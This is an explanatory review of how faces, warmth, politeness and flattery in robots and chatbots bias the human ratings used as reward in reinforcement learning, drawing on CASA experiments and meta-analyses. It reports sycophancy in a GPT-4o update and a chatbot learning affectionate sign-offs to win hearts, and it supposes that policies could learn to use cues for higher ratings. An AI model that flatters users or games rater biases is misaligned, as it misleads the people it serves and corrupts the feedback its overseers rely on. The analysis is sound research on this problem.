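# How social and human-like cues in robots and conversational agents bias human reward

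## How human ratings become reward, and where social cues enter

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a score (the reward) and learns to favour actions that score higher. For many jobs nobody can write the scoring rule in advance, so people supply the score by pressing a button, giving a rating or choosing between two attempts. Robots and conversational agents (programs that talk or write with people) both learn this way. But a face, a glance, an apology or a warm tone can change how someone rates the same performance, which can in turn change what the machine learns.

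Suppose two robots make the same movement but have different faces. Each uses an arm to pick up a soft toy, carry it across a table and drop it just short of the target. One robot has small eyes set high on its screen, while the other has large eyes set lower, in the proportions of an infant's face. A person watches and presses one key for "good" or another for "bad". Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) ran a pilot much like this in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*. The fourteen participants tended to rate the robot with the cuter face more favourably, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

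Each press is human reward, which is a person's approval, rating or choice used as the signal that a system is trained to increase. A press can change the system in two ways, and a friendly face affects each one differently.

### Live training

The older route puts a person beside the machine while it acts. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method with the name TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". At each step the agent is in some state $s$ (roughly, what its sensors report) and takes an action $a$. The trainer approves or disapproves, by button or by voice. TAMER treats those signals as labels on the agent's most recent actions and fits a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$ to them, which predicts how much approval action $a$ would earn in state $s$. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction:

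$$a = \arg\max_{a} \hat{H}(s,a)$$

The function $\hat{H}$ is a simple reward model, which is trained on human ratings to predict them and then supplies ratings in the person's place. The policy is the rule for choosing actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future reward, but TAMER uses only the approval it expects immediately, on the assumption that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's consequences before rating it.

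*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) moved the method to a physical robot, Nexi. The trainer pressed one of two buttons on a presentation remote to give +1 or −1, and the software credited each press to what Nexi had been doing 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. Knox, the only trainer, changed only his button presses and how he moved an object around the robot. He taught Nexi five behaviours, including approaching the object, stopping at a conversational distance from it and turning away from it. The presses depend on the trainer's impression of the robot, which can be wrong, and nearly all the unsuccessful sessions failed because Knox misunderstood what Nexi was doing or sensing. For instance, when the tracking cameras lost the object, the robot kept acting on the old position while Knox judged it by the new one.

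Knox and Stone deliberately left out any score from the task itself, so that the trainer alone decides what counts as good behaviour. This lets people who can't program teach whatever behaviour they prefer. But if an agent's face influences a trainer's rating, nothing in the system can correct that rating.

A TAMER agent only has to rank its actions in the right order, so a social cue that raises all ratings equally harms learning indirectly. Suppose a trainer presses "good" for 80% of correct placements and 40% of short drops. With presses worth +1 and −1, the averages are +0.6 and −0.2. If a friendlier face adds 15 percentage points to both, the averages become +0.9 and +0.1, and the ranking is unchanged. But in the version on Nexi, an action that has received no feedback has a predicted reward of zero, and the robot stops repeating an action only when its predicted reward falls below that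 of an alternative. At −0.2, the robot tries something other than the short drop. At +0.1, it keeps dropping the toy short and may never discover the better action.

### Preference training

A person cannot sit pressing buttons through the hundreds or thousands of hours of practice that harder tasks need. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by asking people about less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and by asking only for comparisons. Their agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Three processes ran side by side:

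1. The policy acted and produced stretches of behaviour.
2. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them.
3. A reward model adjusted its scores to fit the choices so far, and the policy trained to raise those scores.

The policy therefore never meets the person. It meets a prediction of what the person would choose.

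To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r(A)$ is the score of option $A$ (for a clip, the sum of the scores of its moments) and $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$. This probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero gives an even chance, a gap of one gives the higher-scored option about a 73% chance, and a gap of two gives it about 88%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

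Adding the same amount to every option's score does not change the predicted choices, so the scores have no natural zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, therefore describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons and warns against reading it as an absolute measure.

When both options carry the same social cue, its contribution cancels, but when only one does, the contribution is added to that option's score. Suppose two replies do the job equally well, but only one has a warm opening, which is worth 0.4 to the typical rater. People will choose the warm reply about 60% of the time, and the reward model will learn to score it 0.4 higher. It will then give a warm reply the same score as a curt one that does the job better by 0.4.

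Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random answers favor each option equally, so their effect averages out as data accumulate. But if a cue pushes most raters in the same direction, more data of the same kind will only make the reward model fit that bias more closely.

Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists three kinds of training that language models, the programs behind today's conversational agents, go through after learning to predict text: imitating example answers, training on preferences, and rewarding answers that a program can check. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style. Style is therefore a good part of what developers are trying to train at this stage, and it would be a mistake to treat all of its effects on ratings as contamination.

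Developers also collect reactions from ordinary users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. About one message in a thousand receives a heart. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and added it to existing reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than a version that gave them none. Its replies also became more "bubbly", and its scores for helpfulness and safety dropped, though those scores came from reward models too and don't directly measure task performance. Optimizing more strongly for hearts could produce replies that kept ending with "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly, which may explain why the model learned this sign-off.

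In a better-known case, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The company began withdrawing the update three days after release because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and probably amplified the problem. However, the update combined several changes, and the company published no test that isolates the effect of the thumbs data.

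Robotics draws on a wider range of signals. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty studies from 2020 to 2025 in which robots learned from people. The signals included ratings, choices, corrections, demonstrations and brain activity. Each had to be converted into a reward score before a robot could learn from it, and that score doesn't record the reasons behind a person's judgment.

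### Cues, attributions and the things people rate

A social cue is a feature of appearance, movement, voice or wording that people normally read as a sign of a mind, a feeling or a manner. *Toward understanding social cues and signals in human–robot interaction* (Fiore, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes the cue from the social signal, which is the meaning an observer finds in it. For example, an observer may read a robot's fast approach, a cue, as a signal of urgency. Context and culture affect this interpretation, so a designer who adds a cue cannot be sure how people will read it.

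Fiore and colleagues also divide cues into physical ones, such as looks and distance, and behavioural ones, such as gaze, nods and speech. For a learning system, a slightly different distinction matters: whether the policy can produce the cue. A robot's fixed face can distort what it learns about placing a toy, but the robot cannot learn to change its face to earn higher ratings. If its actions include looking up at the trainer, it can learn to do that. A conversational agent that writes its own replies controls every cue in them, including apologies and endearments.

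Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits to something that is not human. Engineers often use the word for human-like design as well, and Bhatti and Robert (2023), in *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, argue that researchers should stop mixing the two. A human-like design encourages people to attribute human traits to a robot but doesn't guarantee that they will. The attribution can also fade as the novelty wears off, even if the design stays the same, and it varies between cultures and settings. An experimenter who records that a robot had a face would therefore have to measure separately whether anybody took the face as a sign of a mind.

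Likeability, perceived competence and task performance also need to be kept separate. Likeability is how pleasant or appealing a person finds the system. Perceived competence is how capable the person judges it to be. Task performance is how well the system did the job, measured without asking for impressions; for the robot arm, it could be the distance between toy and target. The studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed measured satisfaction more often than any other human factor, and only one measured trust. Satisfaction ratings give an evaluator some information, but they don't measure task performance.

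Raters can seldom observe quality directly. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe this problem using the lens model, a psychological account in which people infer qualities they cannot see from cues they can. They reanalysed ratings that 1,396 people gave in 2023 to 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Length, formatting and refusal wording, which the accompanying survey did not ask about, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the qualities it did ask about. Those measures may capture the qualities poorly, and length is hardly a social cue, but the finding still suggests that ratings can depend on features raters were not asked about.

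The cue effect is the change in a rating that a social cue causes when task performance is the same. Writing $p$ for performance:

$$\text{cue effect}(p) = \mathbb{E}[\text{rating} \mid \text{cue}, p] - \mathbb{E}[\text{rating} \mid \text{no cue}, p]$$

The $p$ in brackets allows the effect to vary. A friendly face might add nothing to the rating of a success but a lot to the rating of a failure. To measure the effect, an experimenter needs a matched pair, meaning two versions of one performance that differ only in the cue. Such pairs are hard to build. Lambert illustrates style with a blunt and a warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation. Both recommend practice and rest, but the warm one also suggests picking the one or two points that matter most, so a rater may prefer it for its advice rather than its warmth.

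### When a cue effect is a bias

Some cues carry true information about the task. After the failed sessions with Nexi, Knox and colleagues added an alarm that sounded whenever the robot lost track of the object. If Nexi had instead looked around in apparent confusion, that social cue would have conveyed the same information, and a trainer who took it into account would have rewarded the robot more accurately. This makes experiments harder to interpret. A matched pair holds performance fixed, which removes any link the cue normally has with performance. A cue effect in such a pair shows that raters use the cue, but not whether they are wrong to use it. That depends on how well the cue tracks performance in the machines they ordinarily meet, and training can weaken that link once a policy can produce the cue regardless of how well it performs.

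Other cues are part of what the user wants. Courtesy is part of a receptionist's job, so a courteous robot receptionist deserves its higher rating. The same can be true of advice. In the experiment reported in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), participants rated replies to people who had described a dispute, and versions of those replies rewritten to be more receptive. They preferred the receptive versions even when they thought the person asking was in the wrong, so a wish to see that person vindicated cannot fully explain this preference.

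People can find a voice human-like without preferring to talk to it. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) compares synthetic voices on both measures. Listeners chose the voice from the company Rime over an average system 68% of the time for human-likeness, but only 49% of the time when asked which they would rather talk to. For Google's voice, the share rose from 33% for human-likeness to 49% for preference. Results for the OpenAI and Cartesia voices did not differ significantly between the two measures.

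In the third case, the only one of the three that is plainly a bias, the cue misleads the rater about competence. The rater thinks the system did better than it did, and the cue gave no good reason to think so. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were. A rater who credits the large-eyed robot with placing the toy correctly when the toy fell short would make the same kind of error.

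The same cue can fall under any of these descriptions, depending on the job and on the question the rater is answering. Courtesy is part of good service at a reception desk, but it is irrelevant to whether a robot sorted medicines correctly. When the only option is a button labeled "good", each rater decides privately which question to answer. A user who gives a thumbs-up to an agreeable reply may have wanted encouragement and received it, or may have taken the agreement as evidence of being right. The training data contain the same thumbs-up in both cases.

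## Why people apply social rules to machines

The best-known explanation of why a machine's manner would affect its ratings is "computers are social actors" (CASA), a theory that Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University developed in the early 1990s. According to this theory, people apply to computers the social rules they learned with other people, such as returning favours and sparing feelings. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, extended the idea to television and other media. They claimed that people respond this way automatically, without noticing and despite knowing that the machine has no feelings.

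Reeves and Nass argue that people respond socially to machines because of how humans evolved. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people never needed a way to tell real social partners from imitations. If so, even slight social cues should trigger the response, and neither age nor technical training should prevent it. Reeves and Nass accept that people can stop themselves by deliberately thinking of the machine as a tool, but this takes effort, and they expect it to fail when someone is tired or busy. A trainer who has to watch a robot and press a button within a second of each movement would probably be too busy to do it.

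### The politeness experiment

Nass and his colleagues worked by taking a finding about how people treat each other and replacing one of the people with a computer. For politeness, the finding was that someone who asks "How did I do?" hears kinder answers than a third party who asks the same question about them. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the original scripts closely and describes four steps:

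1. The computer tutored the participant by showing 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. Participants believed that it was choosing facts to suit what they already knew, but everyone saw the same 20 in the same order.
2. It set a multiple-choice test of 12 questions.
3. It told every participant that the same 8 answers were right, and praised its own teaching as it went through them. This made it obvious which rating would be the polite one.
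4. The participant rated the session on adjectives such as "competent", "helpful", "friendly" and "warm", either on the same computer or on an identical one elsewhere.

The screen showed only text, which referred to the computer as "this computer", never as "I". The computer performed the same way for both groups, so the experimenters could attribute a reliable difference in the ratings to which machine collected them.

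In the original experiment, people who rated a computer on that same computer gave it 5.6 on a ten-point index, while those who rated it on another computer gave it 4.5. Answers given on the same computer also varied less, which the experimenters took as a sign of white lies, since honest opinions differ more than polite ones. A 1999 paper by Nass, Moon and Carney, *Are people polite to computers?*, describes two studies with 30 people each. Both included a third group that filled in a paper questionnaire, and in the first study this group also rated the computer lower than the people who answered on it. In the second study the computer had a voice, and the results followed the same pattern.

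Afterwards the participants denied that they had been polite to a machine or ever would be. Reeves and Nass concluded that the politeness was unconscious. The denials fit that conclusion, but people would also deny being polite if the gap had arisen by chance.

A common objection is that participants were being polite to whoever wrote the program. Reeves and Nass answered that no participant reported thinking about the programmer, but their own view that people cannot report why they respond as they do weakens this answer. Their better answer is that the people who used two computers assumed that one person had programmed both, so politeness towards that person should have raised the ratings on either machine.

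### What happened when others tried it

The original effect was enormous by the standards of social psychology. Cohen's $d$, a common measure of size, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. It can be worked out from the test statistic $t$ and the group sizes:

$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

With $t = 3.5$ and ten people per group, $d$ is about 1.6. But the estimate is very imprecise because the sample is so small. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from roughly 0.6 to 2.6.

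Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Both groups rated the computer 5.7 on average, and their answers varied by about the same amount. The standardized difference between the groups was $d$ = −0.03, with an interval of about −0.4 to 0.3. For these participants and this machine, the result rules out an effect anywhere near the size of the original, but not a small one of up to about a third of a standard deviation.

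The replication used a plain desktop computer that never referred to itself as "I", so its result may not extend to today's chatbots, which are far more human-like. People might still be polite to them. But the computer in the original study was just as plain, and Reeves and Nass emphasized how little it had taken to produce politeness. Defenders of the theory who now argue that a text-only desktop has too few social cues are giving up a central part of it.

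Heyselaar notes a possibility that is harder to dismiss, which is that people today may assume all computers share data through the cloud. If so, moving to the next room would not have felt like talking to a third party, and participants may have been polite on both machines. The ratings seem consistent with this, since 5.7 is close to the original "polite" rating of 5.6 and well above the "honest" 4.5. This isn't strong evidence, because the two samples were taken thirty years apart on different continents, and 5.7 may be the later participants' honest opinion. A paper questionnaire might have helped to settle the question, but Heyselaar left that condition out because answering on paper differs from answering on a screen in other ways too.

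A humanoid robot ought to be an easier case for the theory, but one experiment found that people did not rate a robot significantly higher when it asked for the ratings itself. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich had 107 students chat for ninety seconds with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator in another room. Pepper asked about pets and favourite colours and said that it planned to paint the laboratory walls glitter-pink. Then Pepper, a different humanoid robot called NAO or a tablet computer read out the rating questions. On a five-point scale, Pepper's likeability averaged 3.05 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when NAO asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. The differences between Pepper and NAO and between Pepper and the tablet were not statistically significant, either for likeability or for the conversation's quality.

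The Munich team designed their study to detect a medium-to-large effect, so they could have missed a small one. Students also rated the chat's quality above 4 out of 5, so they may have had little reason to tell white lies. The programmer objection still has some support, since students averaged 3.3 out of 5 when asked whether they had thought of "the human behind the machine" while rating.

Handheld computers produced the opposite result. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, had 25 people carry out seven tasks on a device and then say what they liked and disliked about it. They named fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present. Their performance with a device appeared to explain their attitudes much better than its presence did. In a 2018 experiment, 108 people rated a smartphone no higher when they answered on that phone than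 when they answered on another phone supplied by the experimenters. Ratings were lower when people answered on their own phones.

Survey researchers also worry that a human-like interface will lead people to give answers that make them look good. Tourangeau (2001) discusses the evidence from Nass's group as a reason to expect this. But in three studies published in 2003, each with more than 1,000 people, adding pictures or voices to web and telephone surveys produced only one significant effect, which was very small.

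The literature review *Understanding Users' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications* describes the nearest test with a chatbot, an experiment by Rhim and colleagues that compared a humanised survey chatbot with a plain one. People reported more satisfaction with the humanised version and showed more social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. However, the experiment varied the chatbot but not who asked people about it, so the extra satisfaction may reflect a more pleasant survey as well as politeness.

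These results make a large, universal politeness effect very unlikely, though a small or occasional one remains possible. It would probably be weaker than politeness between people, since Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants worked harder to please an interviewer labelled human than one labelled a computer. Everyday behaviour also suggests that any effect is limited. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified how users addressed an AI system across 250,000 conversations, and found 81.5% blunt and only 5.6% polite. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites evidence that politeness towards AI fades during a conversation, and fades faster than between people. These habits are hard to reconcile with the idea that people automatically treat a machine like a person, although somebody who never types "please" might still hesitate to give a low rating.

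CASA predicts that people will rate an agent too highly and too uniformly when the agent itself asks for the rating. The uniformity could do more harm, because if politeness raises the scores of poor performances more than good ones, it shrinks the difference that a learning system has to learn from. The experiments above did not test this, because the machine always performed equally well. The theory also suggests having something other than the rated machine ask the questions, as Reeves and Nass recommended.

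### Novelty and learned habits

Heyselaar suspects that the original effect depended on novelty. In the early 1990s even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and e-mail, so a computer that taught them and commented on their answers would have seemed strange. People often rate unfamiliar technology generously at first. In one three-week study of a chatbot "friend", ratings of its likeability and believability fell with each conversation. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 experiment, also fits this pattern. Human-like wording still gave people a stronger sense of dealing with someone, but the effects were generally smaller than in the earlier experiment.

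Novelty explains the politeness result less well than it first appears to. Everyone in the original experiment had just used the same unfamiliar tutor, so enthusiasm for it should have raised the ratings given on both machines. Novelty could produce a gap between those ratings only by making people more polite, and other experiments count against that. None of the participants in the study by Goldstein and colleagues had used a handheld computer before, and only 5 of the 107 students in the Munich study had previously taken part in a robot experiment, yet neither study found the politeness effect.

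If novelty raises ratings, they should start high and then decline, no matter who collects them. An agent's reward would fall over the weeks even if its behaviour stayed the same, and an evaluator comparing a new agent with a familiar one would favour the new one.

Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a stronger CASA*, propose that people develop social habits specific to machines instead of applying the ones they use with each other. For example, a user might dismiss a chatbot's request for feedback out of habit, as they would a pop-up window. Such habits would account for much of the inconsistency between experiments, but they also make the theory harder to test, because its predictions depend on what a particular person has learned.

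In *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Lombard and Xu (2021) keep more of the original theory but rank the cues. They argue that a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice or a human or animal shape can each produce a social response on its own. Language, size and most kinds of movement are weaker and may produce none. People should therefore inflate their ratings more for an agent with a face than for one that only writes. The Munich result fits this view poorly, although Pepper kept still and spoke in a computer voice while asking for its ratings.

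Lombard and Xu also cite a 1993 experiment in which changing a computer's voice affected people's judgments of its accuracy and fairness more than changing the physical computer did. So people may see a conversational agent as a different machine only if its voice or persona changes, and moving the same chatbot to another screen might not affect how they judge it.

### Who anthropomorphises, and when

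CASA treats people as much alike. The three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, which Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published in 2007, tries to explain why they differ. It holds that people attribute human traits to a thing more readily under three conditions:

- Knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to fit, as it does when a robot has a face.
- They want to understand and predict what the thing will do. Thinking "it wants the ball" is a quick way to make sense of a confusing machine.
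- They want company. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) describes this as a need for social contact that objects can fill when other people are absent.

If attributing a mind to an agent makes people kinder to it, the theory predicts that the ratings it collects about itself will be most inflated when the rater is lonely and the agent is human-like and hard to predict. Ratings from an engineer checking a familiar tool should show little or no inflation. This could be a problem for training, because a half-trained robot behaves erratically, so people may be most inclined to see a mind in it when its performance is worst.

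People who come to see a machine as more human-like do not always treat it more considerately. For *One size fits all?*, Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026) lent a small robot called Cozmo to 32 people for three days in 2021. Before and after, participants did a task that measured consideration by whether they left the robot a choice, for example by taking one of two identical pens instead of the odd one. By the third day they saw Cozmo as more human-like, but they were no more considerate towards it. In Munich, anthropomorphism and a general tendency to give agreeable answers together explained only 9% of the variation in how people rated the conversation, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

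People who attribute intentions to a machine may also blame it. A trainer who thinks a robot dropped a toy out of carelessness could punish it more harshly than one who blames a faulty gripper.

### Halo, warmth and competence

The halo effect changes what people think of a machine, whereas politeness changes what they are willing to say about it. In the halo effect, a good general impression raises people's ratings of specific, unrelated qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after noticing that army officers who rated a man highly on one quality, such as physique, tended to rate him highly on others, such as intelligence and leadership.

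A halo effect does not depend on who asks for the rating. Someone who believes a charming robot is skilful will say so to the robot, to a tablet or to a researcher. The politeness experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about halo effects, because both groups had met the same computer and any halo would have raised both ratings equally. Heyselaar's null result does not rule out this source of bias, and having a third party collect the ratings would not remove it.

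Those experiments also combined "competent" and "knowledgeable" with "warm" and "likable" in a single index, so a higher score could mean that people thought the computer more capable, more pleasant or both. A 2009 experiment with a life-sized virtual character, Max, rated these qualities separately. The 63 participants rated Max as more competent when he questioned them himself than when they filled in a questionnaire in the same room ($d = 0.66$), but no friendlier. Neither a halo effect nor ordinary politeness would predict this pattern. However, the experiment used four scales and a small sample, so its single significant result may be due to chance.

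*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) provides better evidence that a relationship can change perceived competence. In the study, 56 students ranked 12 items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert. A computer then discussed each item with them, giving everyone the same information, but the experimenters told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. These students found the information more relevant, helpful, insightful and friendly. They also moved their own rankings closer to the computer's, which suggests that they were more convinced and not just being polite. Calling the student and computer the "blue team" did not have these effects on its own.

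Nass and colleagues acknowledged that all their measures might reflect one general good or bad feeling, a halo effect. They thought this unlikely because most of the measures were not highly correlated.

Psychologists often divide impressions of other people into warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can act on it). A halo effect from warmth to competence would lead people to judge a friendly agent more capable than a curt one that did equally good work. But in a 1994 experiment from Nass's laboratory, people thought a computer that criticised others was smarter than one that praised them. A severe manner can look like high standards, so an agent that learned to be warm might become more likeable but seem less competent.

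### Favours and flattery

Social rules can also make raters harsher. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) reported an experiment in which people worked longer and did better work for a computer that had helped them earlier than for a different computer. The data also showed signs of retaliation. If people reciprocate in ratings as well, they will rate an agent that has just been useful higher than it deserves, and one that has just failed lower. Unlike politeness, this would widen the gap between ratings of good and bad performance, so the ratings would still train a learning system toward better performance.

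Flattery from a computer can affect people even when they know it isn't based on their performance. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people played a game in which a computer asked yes-or-no questions to guess an animal they had thought of. One group received praise they believed was sincere, a second received the same kind of praise but knew it was unrelated to what they had done, and a third received neutral feedback. Compared with the neutral group, the second group felt better, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. Their responses were similar to those of the players who believed the praise.

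This experiment had about 14 people per group, so it calls for the same caution as the original politeness result. If the effect is real, though, it is a more serious problem for human reward, because it predicts that an agent that praises its raters will receive higher ratings even when someone else collects them, and that warning raters that the praise is empty will not fully remove the bias.

Today's chatbots can also flatter less openly. Cheng (2025) uses the term "social sycophancy" for replies that affirm a user's actions, perspective or self-image. A chatbot can do this even while disagreeing, for example by telling a worried user "No, you did not do anything wrong". Often there is no correct answer to check such a reply against. The players flattered in 1997 knew that the praise meant nothing, but participants in three experiments described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's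 perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

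## Human-like appearance and physical presence

Lombard and Xu count a human shape among the few cues strong enough to produce a social response on their own. Many robotics experiments bear on this claim because they compare a more human-like robot with a plainer one. Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch combined 187 results from 78 such studies, with about 6,000 participants, in *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (2021). Overall, human-like design improved how people saw robots, felt about them and behaved towards them. The evidence that it improved the work people and robots did together was much weaker.

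### Impressions and performance

Roesler and colleagues express each result as $d$, the effect-size measure used in the politeness experiments. Because $d$ is relative to the spread of individual scores, researchers can combine results from different scales, such as a five-point rating and a completion time. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, $d$ can also be converted into the chance that a random person who met the human-like robot scores higher than a random person who met the plain one.

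| Outcome | $d$ | Chance of a higher score with the human-like robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.73 | 70% |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.65 | 68% |
| Likeability | 0.61 | 67% |
| Task performance | 0.26 | 57% |

The studies do not establish that human-like design improves a robot's task performance, but they do not rule it out either. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.22 to 0.74, which includes zero and all three of the other figures in the table. Human-like design could therefore improve performance as much as it improves trust, or make it slightly worse, so the data do not show that human-like robots seem cleverer without working any better. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 either side of the average would take roughly twenty times as much comparable data.

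TU Berlin's announcement *Friend or Tool?* (2021) reports that a better impression of a robot does not necessarily come with better performance. Performance here means how well a person and a robot work together. Even a real gain might therefore come from the person understanding the robot better or trying harder, and would not show that the robot itself had become more skilful.

The figure of 0.65 for perceived intelligence isn't a direct measure of bias either, because the robots in each comparison may not have performed equally well. A robot that moves in a more human way may also be easier to follow, and would then deserve part of its higher rating.

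A robot's performance still matters to the people who judge it. According to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues found that trust correlated more strongly with a robot's performance (0.60) than with its other attributes (0.45). *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) takes a different view, describing trust as depending increasingly on a robot's form and personality and less on its measured performance. Appearance can bias a trust rating, but the rating can still give some indication of how well the robot works.

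### Which features matter, and for which jobs

A robot can be human-like in how it looks, moves, communicates or is described. In the meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues, human-like movement, communication and combinations of features improved outcomes, but a name or backstory alone did not. A policy could therefore learn to exaggerate the features with the clearer effects.

Human-like features had consistent benefits for social robots, such as those in care or teaching, but not for robots that people use as tools. Roesler suggests in TU Berlin's announcement that these features can obscure an industrial robot's purpose and so reduce trust in it. They helped most when they served the task, for example when a robot's eyes show what it is working on.

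*Calm beats cute*, a 2026 experiment, also suggests that people judge a robot partly by how well its design suits its job. It compared four designs for a "breathing companion" robot. Participants found a meditative humanoid and a cartoonish one equally human-like, but rated the meditative one more competent, at 3.75 on average versus 3.45. A machine-like version averaged 3.28. Perceived human-likeness explained only about 5% of the variation in competence ratings and was more closely related to warmth.

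In another 2026 experiment, *Humans vs. Robots*, participants saw pointing gestures by a human hand and two robot hands. The experiment found no link between human-likeness and trust after controlling for other impressions. Such controls can hide a halo effect, in which human-likeness raises trust by improving those impressions. But human-likeness was the only impression that differed between the hands, so a hidden halo effect is a less likely explanation for the null result.

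### In the room or on a screen

People trained Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots by comparing short video clips, whereas Knox trained the robot Nexi in person. If a robot's physical presence changes how people rate it, findings from one setup may not apply to the other.

Earlier reviews favoured physically present robots. Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experiments and concluded that robots were more persuasive, made a better impression and improved users' performance more in person than on a screen. People responded no differently to a physical robot shown on a screen than to an animated character, which suggests that being in the same room matters more than having a physical body.

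*Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* reports Li's comparison of robots in person with robots on video. Of 39 effects in 12 studies, 79% favoured the robot in the room and 10% favoured the robot on video. But these counts give a trivial difference in a tiny study the same weight as a large difference in a big study, so an evaluator cannot use them to estimate how much physical presence changes a rating.

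Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of physical presence using Nico, a robot with only an upper body, which asked people to do small jobs in a home-like room. Nico was physically there for 22 participants and appeared on a screen for another 22. Liang and Nejat (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis on Remote HRI and In-Person HRI*, report that people completed more of the tasks and responded faster when Nico was present. The difference was especially clear when it asked them to throw books into a rubbish bin. Participants also found the interaction more natural when Nico was in the room.

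However, obeying a robot is different from thinking it competent, and the other studies that Liang and Nejat describe give mixed results on both:

- In one, 60 students answered puzzles and then heard feedback from the small humanoid NAO. They changed their answers more often, and found NAO more credible, when it was in the room.
- In another, 90 adults copied NAO's exercise movements. Their ratings of its intelligence, human-likeness and likeability did not differ significantly between the room and the screen.
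- Eighteen high-school students found Pepper more sociable and human-like in person, but no more intelligent or trustworthy.
- In a shopping mall, with 7,685 participants, a robot in person got people more involved than one on a screen but did not make them more compliant.

A more recent meta-analysis, *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025), found no reliable difference between meeting a robot in person and meeting it on a screen or in virtual reality. It included only studies that compared the same type of robot in person and virtually. The average correlations with how people met the robot were −0.01 for anthropomorphism, −0.12 for social presence (the sense of being with another social being) and −0.19 for engagement, and none was statistically significant.

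The null result for anthropomorphism is more informative than the one for social presence. For anthropomorphism, the 95% interval of −0.18 to 0.15 makes a large average effect unlikely. The interval for social presence, −0.41 to 0.16, is much wider and includes large negative effects, since a correlation of −0.41 corresponds to a $d$ of about −0.9. Each average is based on only 9 to 11 studies, and results varied between studies much more than chance would explain, so presence may matter in some settings and not in others. Esterwood and colleagues tested whether the difference between screens and virtual reality explained the variation, and found that it did not.

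These results also do not directly overturn Li's conclusions about persuasion and user performance, because Esterwood and colleagues analysed neither. They left out perceived competence, likeability and trust as well. They cite a separate meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues, in which physical robots had an advantage on objective measures but not on self-reports. If that pattern is right, a robot's physical presence changes how people behave around it more than how they rate it.

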